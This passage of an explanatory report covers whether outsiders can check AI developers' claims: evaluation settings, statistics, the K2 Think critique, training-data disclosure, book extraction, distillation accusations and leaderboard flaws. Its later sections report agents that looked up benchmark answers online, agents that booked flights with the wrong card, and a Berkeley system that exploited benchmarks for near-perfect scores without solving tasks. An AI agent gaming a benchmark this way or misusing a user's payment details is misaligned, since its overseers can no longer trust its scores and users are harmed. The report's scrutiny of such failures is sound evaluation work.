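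The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing if the tester allows ten attempts and counts any success. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is closer to what a user can get from the model when it is easy to see which attempt worked, as it often is with code, while the lower score is fairer when the user has to act on the first answer.

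The grader also introduces errors. If a grading model rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, a true score of 80% becomes 77% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). Switching graders could change the score by as much as the gap between two competing models.

Elicitation, the testers' term for the combined effort to get the best out of a model, accounts for some of the largest gaps between published results. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, scored so that the starting code earns 0 and an expert's reference solution earns 1. In results from November 2024, METR scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the updated version, often called 3.6) at 0.51 on part of the test. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 0.21 for the older model on the same part and 0.24 for the new one. The two testers' scores for the older model differed by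 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. It gave models a single attempt at such tasks, whereas METR often reports the best of several runs, which may account for some of the difference.

The discrepancy in Meta's results was more serious. Meta had used tests of cyberattack ability to argue that a model was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods of eliciting the model's abilities, its success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, but its tests had not been good enough to show this.

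A company has a strong incentive to elicit a model's best performance when advertising it, but not when arguing that it is too weak to be dangerous. In that case a low score helps the company, and a tester can produce one without being dishonest, just by stopping early. Having someone else rerun the test and try harder is therefore especially useful for checking claims that a model *cannot* do something.

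### How much of a gap is chance?

Two testers who use the same settings will still get slightly different scores if they draw different questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of the ones the tester could have asked, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%.

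If a rival model scores 83%, its standard error is about 2.7 points. If each model answered a separate sample of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.8² + 2.7²), or 3.9 points, which is larger than the three-point lead itself. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this wide in more than 40% of such comparisons. The tester would need more than 1,300 questions per model for a three-point lead to be twice its standard error.

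Testers can get a more precise estimate by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. If the models disagreed on only ten of the 200, and the rival was right on eight of those, the lead would still be three points but its standard error would fall to about 1.6 points. An outsider needs the answers to each question to do this calculation, and a system card that prints only totals does not include them. These formulas account only for chance. Changing the prompt or grader adds uncertainty that asking more questions does not reduce.

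### ETH Zurich and K2 Think

On 9 September 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The university announced that it outperformed "flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger" (MBZUAI, 2025). *K2-Think*, the technical report by Cheng, Fan and colleagues, presented it as matching or beating much larger models. The report's headline figure was an average of 67.99 across four sets of competition mathematics. According to a summary of the report, this put K2 Think above DeepSeek v3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

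Researchers at ETH Zurich published a critique the same month called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They compared the training data with the test questions, examined how the report had scored competing models, and ran K2 Think themselves on MathArena, their own collection of recent competition problems.

The comparison in the report was uneven. K2 Think had three attempts at each problem, and a second, unidentified model picked the best answer. The second model also wrote a plan for K2 Think to follow. The competing models had one attempt and no help. GPT-OSS ran at medium reasoning effort instead of high, and the versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models appeared to be outdated. At least 87 of the 173 problems from one test, Omni-MATH, had been in K2 Think's training data.

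Omni-MATH also accounted for 66% of the average score, because every problem counted equally and it supplied 173 of the 263 problems. The other three tests have 30 problems each. Omni-MATH was the only one of the four on which K2 Think beat both of the larger models.

| Test | Problems | K2 Think | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 82.5 |
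| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 73.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Omni-MATH (hard) | 173 | 60.7 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| Average, each problem counted equally | 263 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Average, each test counted equally | 263 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 77.8 |

If each test counts equally, K2 Think drops from first place to third on the developers' own numbers. Neither method of averaging is wrong, but a ranking that depends on which one is used is weak evidence that one model is better. K2 Think's lead over GPT-OSS 120B was also only 0.8 points, while the standard error on 263 problems at this level is about 2.9.

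The Zurich group tested K2 Think on MathArena and found it capable but well short of the larger models it was supposed to match. The group runs MathArena, so it had some interest in treating that benchmark as the fair test, but its objections about attempts and weighting rest on the K2 Think report alone. The developers could fairly answer that they had disclosed the three attempts and the planning step, and had called K2 Think a "reasoning system" and not just a model. A buyer may well care how the whole system performs, but then the other models should have had the same aids, which would probably have raised their scores too.

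The Zurich group could do all this because the developers had released the model's weights and the data they had used to train it further. Without the data, the researchers could have shown that K2 Think did worse on fresh problems but would have had to guess why. K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose original training data is not public, so the check covered only the later stages of training. In January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) and its partners launched a 70-billion-parameter successor built on the university's own base model. They described the new model as open from end to end, starting with the original training data. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) links to the dataset, the code and the model. None of this corrects the first comparison, but outsiders can search all of the new model's training data for test questions.

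### The Oxford proposal

K2 Think's claim was about mathematics, and the developers had released almost everything a critic needed. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in AI safety, the more consequential a claim is, the less able outsiders are to reproduce it, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". They place ordinary machine-learning results, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a public set of labelled images), at the most reproducible end, since researchers can usually get the code, the weights and a fixed test. They place red-team summaries and conclusions about systemic risk at the other end.

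The ranking is the group's own judgement. Part of the pattern would exist under any rules, because no single test produces a verdict such as "low", but secrecy explains much of the rest. The group's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, chosen because it was the most cooperative case they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside institutes published evaluations, but key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted and many of the capability results came from internal methods.

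Chouldechova and colleagues found that differences in reported jailbreak success often come from how the testers measured it rather than from the quality of the attacks. An outsider can discover this kind of problem only by seeing the prompts and the grading.

The group would require researchers who submit frontier safety papers to NeurIPS to include an inventory of their safety claims. For each claim, they would state its scope, list the materials needed to evaluate it and describe uncertainties, such as changes to the model since the test. They would also assign each claim to one of three tiers.

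| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Release creates no serious extra risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or a substitute, model version, instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| 2. Controlled | Release would be risky but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
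| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, the reasons for secrecy, and wording cut back to what the evidence supports | Context only, never a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Tier 1 is the default. Reviewers could challenge an author's choice of tier, and a confidential panel could move material to a more open one. This arrangement is based on the Association for Computing Machinery's badge system for research materials, which lets authors show proprietary work to reviewers without publishing it. Some companies already do part of this. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 commits the company to giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. In one evaluation, Anthropic also used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that later runs would search the same material.

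Reporting standards would help authors fill in such an inventory. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, sets out what a developer should report about a dangerous-capability test, beginning with chemical and biological risks. It covers the threat the test relates to, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how well people did on the same tasks, and what result would have changed the conclusion. Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed the same year, state who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. A reader with both documents could have seen at once whether METR and Anthropic gave Claude the same number of attempts on RE-Bench. Neither document lets anyone rerun a secret test, and a developer can accurately report a poor evaluation.

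### Would it work?

Dangerous test materials are the hardest case. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may need a detailed answer key, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The third tier forbids authors to draw a strong conclusion from evidence that nobody else may see, which is an honest way to handle this problem. But if a university group found a model above a danger threshold and could not safely share its materials even with a panel, the same rule would make it present its warning as context. That caution seems right for a claim that a model is safe, but it is much less attractive for a warning, because ignoring a true warning may do far more harm than investigating a false one.

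A review panel might need a few days to read prompts and grading rules, but repeating a large test of AI agents can take weeks and a great deal of computing. The second tier requires only that the panel have access, not that it rerun the tests. A panel that only read the materials might catch an unfair comparison like the one in the K2 Think report, since the report described its three attempts. It would be less likely to notice that a model could score 0.51 where the developer had got 0.21, because that requires running the model. Much of the value of a confidential review would therefore depend on a computing budget that the conference doesn't have.

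A conference cannot compel companies to take part. NeurIPS can reject a paper, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish their most important safety claims in system cards and risk reports on their own websites, where they need no reviewer's approval. A company that disliked the proposed rules could keep its claims there and send the conference only its less contentious research. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules only for reviewing papers, not for releases. They expect the influence to be indirect, because system cards cite NeurIPS research, European officials use peer-reviewed work when they develop standards, and other major conferences have copied earlier NeurIPS rules on reproducibility and ethics.

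The rules would bind academics much more tightly than companies, at least at first, because university researchers, unlike companies, need to publish. Anthropic would still have written "low" and OpenAI "sufficiently minimize" in September 2026, unless a regulator or a large customer had asked which tier the evidence belonged to.

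## Can outsiders establish what a model was trained on?

The researchers who found test problems in K2 Think's training data could search that data because the developers had published it. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to rely on what a company discloses about where its data came from and how it obtained and processed it, or infer something about the data from the model's behaviour.

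What a model was trained on affects what its test scores mean. If the training data contains questions or answers from a test, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Suppose half the questions in a test were in the training data, and the model gets 80% of those right but only 50% of the others. The developer would report 65%, which is 15 points above the model's score on unseen questions. In general, if a fraction *c* of the questions was in the training data, and the model scores *s* on those and *u* on the rest, contamination adds *c*(*s* − *u*) to the result, provided the two groups are equally hard. Contamination can also raise safety scores. A model trained on the prompts in a refusal benchmark may learn to refuse those prompts but still answer similar ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore list the failure to report overlap between training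 and test data as one of the gaps in the evidence for safety claims.

Provenance also matters when a company claims to have obtained its data or its model lawfully. A company that trained on a novel may have bought a copy or downloaded one from a pirate site. Both copies contain the same words, so nobody can tell from the model's output which one the company used.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, awarding one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 40.69. Companies were least open about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They earned an average of 15% of the available points in this area, and eight earned none. They averaged 31% on how they had acquired the data. None adequately disclosed how far their training data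 overlapped with the tests used to evaluate their models.

| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The average for the whole index fell from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and scored a different set of companies. The low scores for training data are more informative than the fall, because training data was also a weak area in both earlier editions.

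Like Bucknall and colleagues, Wan and colleagues think that the risk of copyright lawsuits discourages companies from describing their data. That can't be the whole explanation, because IBM disclosed all the information about its data that the index covers and was the only company to name its licensed sources. The index measures only whether a company has disclosed something, so a company could earn a point for an inaccurate description.

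*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only developers can report authoritatively on where a model's training data came from. The study examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It graded each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Third-party evaluations still scored higher, averaging 2.64 compared with 0.77 for developers' reports.

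Provenance was not one of the seven topics the team scored, so this conclusion is the team's judgement rather than a measurement. The closest topic was the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned these conditions, and the team found no third-party evaluations of them. An outsider can test a model for bias by sending it prompts, but needs the company's records to find out whom the company paid to label its data. In interviews, developers told the team that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

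Peer review hasn't solved the problem either. In September 2025, *Nature* published a paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a post titled *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher in AI governance praised the model but complained that the main text described the training data in a single sentence, as coming from the internet. The 83-page supplement gave the number of maths problems and the amount of code, but not where the material came from or whether it was under copyright.

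The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Companies must identify the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, and any commercially available general-purpose models that generated synthetic training data. They do not have to list individual works, so an author could learn that a company had used a large collection of books but not necessarily whether a particular novel was in it. They also do not have to report overlap with benchmarks. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

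### Searching for test questions

When the training data is public, a researcher can search it for the questions in a test, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. Searching for short runs produces false alarms because unrelated texts share common phrases, but searching for long runs misses reworded or translated questions. Finding a question also does not prove that the model learned the answer, since the web page may have included the question without the answer. A careful researcher therefore uses the search to divide the test into suspect and clean questions, then compares the model's scores on the two groups.

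When the training data is secret, a researcher can compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones written after its training ended. A sharp drop suggests that the model had memorised some of the old questions, but it could also mean that the new ones are harder. To tell which, the researcher can test a second model released before the old questions were published. That model cannot have seen either set, so any drop in its score reflects difficulty or chance.

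Suppose the suspect model falls from 80% to 70% and the second model from 66% to 60%, so the suspect model drops four points more. With 200 questions in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of this extra drop is about 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance. This method can detect heavy contamination, but it often misses amounts large enough to change the order of two closely matched models. Some testers avoid the problem by keeping their questions private.

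### Guessing from a model's confidence

Another method, called membership inference, tries to determine whether a model saw a particular text by measuring how well the model predicts it. For a text of *n* tokens, the tester takes the probability *pᵢ* that the model gave to each actual token and calculates the average loss:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*)

A low loss means that the model assigned the text a high probability. The tester chooses a threshold and concludes that the model was trained on any text whose loss falls below it.

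A model may predict a text well because it was trained on it, but also because the text is simple or conventional, or because other pages quote it. Testers need to know the false-positive rate, which is the share of unseen texts that the test wrongly flags as training data. To measure it, they need texts that the model definitely did not see but that otherwise resemble the suspected ones. Outsiders rarely have such a sample for a commercial model. They can be confident that it did not see anything written after its training ended, but newer texts mention different events and use different vocabulary, so a test that separates old articles from new ones may only be detecting their age.

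If a tester misjudges a test's false-positive rate, results that are mostly wrong can look mostly right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old articles were in the training data, and a test catches half of those. The tester tries the test on recent articles and finds that it wrongly flags 1% of them. If that rate also held for the old articles, the test would flag 50 articles that were in the training data and nine that weren't, so 85% of its flags would be correct. But if old articles are easier to predict and the true rate for them is 20%, the test would wrongly flag 180, and only 22% of its flags would be correct. Testing a larger number of recent articles would not reveal the mistake, because it would not measure the rate for old ones.

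A publisher can create a proper comparison, but only before the model is trained. It might write 100 equally natural versions of a sentence, publish one at random and keep the other 99 secret. A model that was not trained on the published version has only a 1% chance of predicting it better than all the others. The same method works for a benchmark whose questions have no natural order, because a model that was not trained on the file would not be expected to predict the published order better than random rearrangements of it.

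These tests need token probabilities, so outsiders can run them on any model whose weights they can download, but often not on commercial ones.

### Extracting memorised books

In extraction, a researcher tries to get a model to reproduce a text from its training data and compares the result with the original. This requires only the model's replies. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and Yale, tested four commercial models this way in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They tried 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright.

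The researchers used software to find identical runs of words in the book and the output, join runs separated by small gaps, and discard any resulting passage with fewer than 100 matching words. They then divided the total number of remaining matching words by the length of the book. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words |
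|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the runs that recovered the most text, so these results do not rank the models. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. In most of the other experiments, the team recovered 10% of a book or less, though even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that came from Grok was about 3,700 words.

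The researchers had not seen the companies' training data, but they argue that a long enough match shows that the text was in it. Suppose a model that had never seen a book could still guess each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. Allowing small gaps makes a match more likely, but not nearly enough to explain matches of thousands of words. Extraction therefore does not depend on a measured false-positive rate in the way that membership inference does. As a check, the researchers also tried and failed to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended.

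The method can't show that a book was absent from the training data. The team couldn't extract *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, from any of the four models, even though it came from Books3, a collection that AI developers have commonly used for training. The models may not have been trained on it, or they may have learned from it without memorising it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but it may have memorised more of the book.

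The amount a model memorises also depends heavily on the model and the book. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 200 books from Books3, using models with downloadable weights. In extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book. An average memorisation rate across all the training data would therefore be of little use to an author asking about one novel.

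Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice, but the paper records no reply from xAI. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though Ahmed and colleagues do not link this to their research. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

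The results seem to conflict with what companies had told the US Copyright Office. *AI's Memorization Crisis*, a January 2026 article in The Atlantic, quotes a 2023 letter in which OpenAI denied that models "store copies" of their training data. Google had made a similar statement. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a copy. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, worked on the study of 200 books and has represented Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases. He told The Atlantic that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that a model contains a copy, authors could ask them to order the model destroyed.

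In two US cases, judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. Extracting text from the models could supply that evidence. A German court has ruled that text memorised in a model can be an infringing copy, and OpenAI's case there was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

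Even extracting every word would not show how the company obtained the book or whether it had paid for it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of using pirated copies of books, according to PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models*.

### The distillation accusations

A developer can also train a model on text from another model, including one made by another company. This is called distillation, and many developers use it legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of those models' terms of use.

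In their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies also allege that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and they describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Some allegations are specific, such as that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

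For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the American models and the abilities that each company supposedly copied, but gives no request logs, account records or matching outputs that an outsider could examine. The timeline for DeepSeek is also unclear. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but the advisory does not specify any.

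Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt, so using its output would not require a hidden account. The accusations may still be true, and the agencies may well have evidence that they cannot publish, but outsiders have to take the central claims on trust.

Anthropic has separately accused seven China-based labs of running distillation campaigns against Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. A token count can show that a campaign was large, but showing that it was the "core" of a company's strategy would require comparing models trained with and without that data.

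University researchers could test part of the accusation themselves, because several of the accused companies release their models' weights. They could check whether a Chinese model's phrasing, mistakes and reasoning resemble those of the American model it was allegedly distilled from more closely than those of other models. They would again need to compare it with models of similar ability whose developers are known not to have distilled the American one. Such models are hard to find, because AI-written text is now common on the web and developers may collect it by accident. For the same reason, a model that calls itself Claude has not necessarily been distilled from Claude.

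A planted marker would give stronger evidence. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. If a company chose some of these alterations at random and recorded them, researchers could later check whether the Chinese model reproduced them more often than chance would predict. This test would work much like the publisher's 100 sentences and would have a known false-positive rate. It could show that the company's answers had reached the training data, though possibly through a dataset that someone else had collected and shared.

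The accused companies could also disclose more. One indicator in the Transparency Index is whether a developer names the models its own model was derived from, including any it distilled. Seven of the 13 companies did so in 2025, but outsiders had no independent way to check that the lists were complete.

DeepSeek had denied part of the charge before the advisory appeared. In 2025 it told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data would contain some AI-written text. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. That defence leaves open whether these companies used hidden accounts for distillation. An independent researcher would need the request logs to settle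 that question, and the American companies making the complaint hold those logs.

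## Do shared benchmarks settle disputes between rival claims?

Outsiders can compare two models' performance without either company's records if they can give both models the same test. K2 Think's developers gave their own system three attempts at each problem and rival systems one. A shared benchmark prevents such unequal treatment if someone other than the developers runs it and uses the same tasks, settings and scoring for every model.

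### HELM and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) created HELM, a well-known system for running shared benchmarks. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, this free software puts benchmarks such as GPQA into a standard format and runs them on different companies' models through one interface. Readers can inspect individual prompts and replies, so a developer who disputes a score can point to any answers the grader got wrong.

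In *HELM Arabic* (2025), Mai, Taleb and Elhagry worked with the company Arabic.AI to extend HELM to seven Arabic-language benchmarks. Arabic.AI's model ranked first, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. A competitor could search the models' replies for grading errors, but the replies would not show how much say the company had in choosing the benchmarks.

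Researchers can no longer use HELM's leaderboards to compare the newest models. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since 1 June 2026 but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Claude Fable 5 came out eight days later, so neither it nor any later model has an official HELM score.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to compare. An agent needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control software around the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of their chosen models with the same scaffold. The Princeton-based team built a common system and ran nine models on the nine benchmarks, making 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000.

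The choice of scaffold affected the ranking. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have given one company an advantage, even though every model faced the same conditions. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to test and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, yet their scores were only about two percentage points apart.

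Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs of the runs, checked a sample of its findings by hand, and found problems that the final scores did not show. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team threw out the results from a scaffold supplied with one benchmark because it contained some of the benchmark's own examples.

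Even an official leaderboard can badly underestimate a model. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on this benchmark with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the Princeton team's own scaffold. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grades, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The team has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard and now studies how reliably agents behave.

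### Publishing the best of many private scores

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, compares models without fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

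Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A 100-point lead means that voters should prefer A about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private variants of a model on Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

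Publishing only the highest rating among several variants can raise the published rating even when all the variants are equally good, because a rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose each variant has a true rating of 1200, measured with a standard error of 10 points. A single rating is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of several will usually be too high.

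| Equally good variants tested | Average of the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

The calculation assumes that luck affects each variant independently. Singh and colleagues ran a minimal test on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

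Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose the higher rating benefits from this noise. The software developer Simon Willison similarly complained that Arena's first public response had skipped over the problem of companies picking their best result.

Arena had a better answer about the size of the effect. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as people cast new votes. If a model's score is 11 points too high after the first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes will cut the error to 5.5 points, and after 30,000 votes in total it will be about one point. Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily.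 The paper reports the results of that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in a summary but 50 points for 20 in the main text.

However, new votes remove only the luck. If the variants really differ, the developer can pick the one that Arena's voters like best, and that advantage will last. Arena considers this a good use of testing because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will end up with models that suit Arena's voters without being better for other purposes. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional"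 until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to get the same questions right and so give the developer fewer separate chances to get lucky. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

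Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbours on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed questions. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing evidence that it was better, even if its developer had tried only one variant. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, differ by less than the error in the tests used to grade them.

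### Construct validity

A large and reliable lead can still be irrelevant if the benchmark lacks construct validity, meaning it measures the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which 29 experts assessed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences.

The reviewers separate a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the key. A weakness in any of the three can undermine a claim based on the benchmark. Problems from AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

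About 78% of the reviewed papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of most of the papers could not tell whether a small difference between models was due to chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Its categories also required judgement. When two experts independently assessed the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

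Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They were more cautious about using it as evidence of general logical reasoning, and noted that models do much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

Researchers can test construct validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs to look for. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores on these benchmarks should also be less closely related to their scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If two companies each claim the best model for mathematics but cite different benchmarks, a researcher can check for both signs before deciding whether the companies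 disagree.

### Points for unsolved tasks

A high score on some agent benchmarks does not show that the agent did the work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system at the University of California, Berkeley, that searches benchmarks for ways to earn points dishonestly. It obtained near-perfect scores on most of the ten popular agent benchmarks they tested, without solving a single task. They also found that many of the flaws could be repaired, and reduced the share of exploitable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly all to under 10%.

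An agent may also benefit from a faulty grader without trying to cheat. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that opened a chapter it was supposed to summarise, stopped, and wrote nothing. The benchmark's check flagged the submission as invalid, but the grading program gave it full marks.

These findings do not show how many published scores are false, because the Berkeley team was looking for exploits that an ordinary agent may never use. Someone has to read a particular agent's logs, as the Princeton team did, to find out whether it got its score legitimately. Outsiders cannot do this when a company publishes only a total.

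### When a good model doesn't help its users

Medical chatbots allow an unusually direct test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of common medical situations and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

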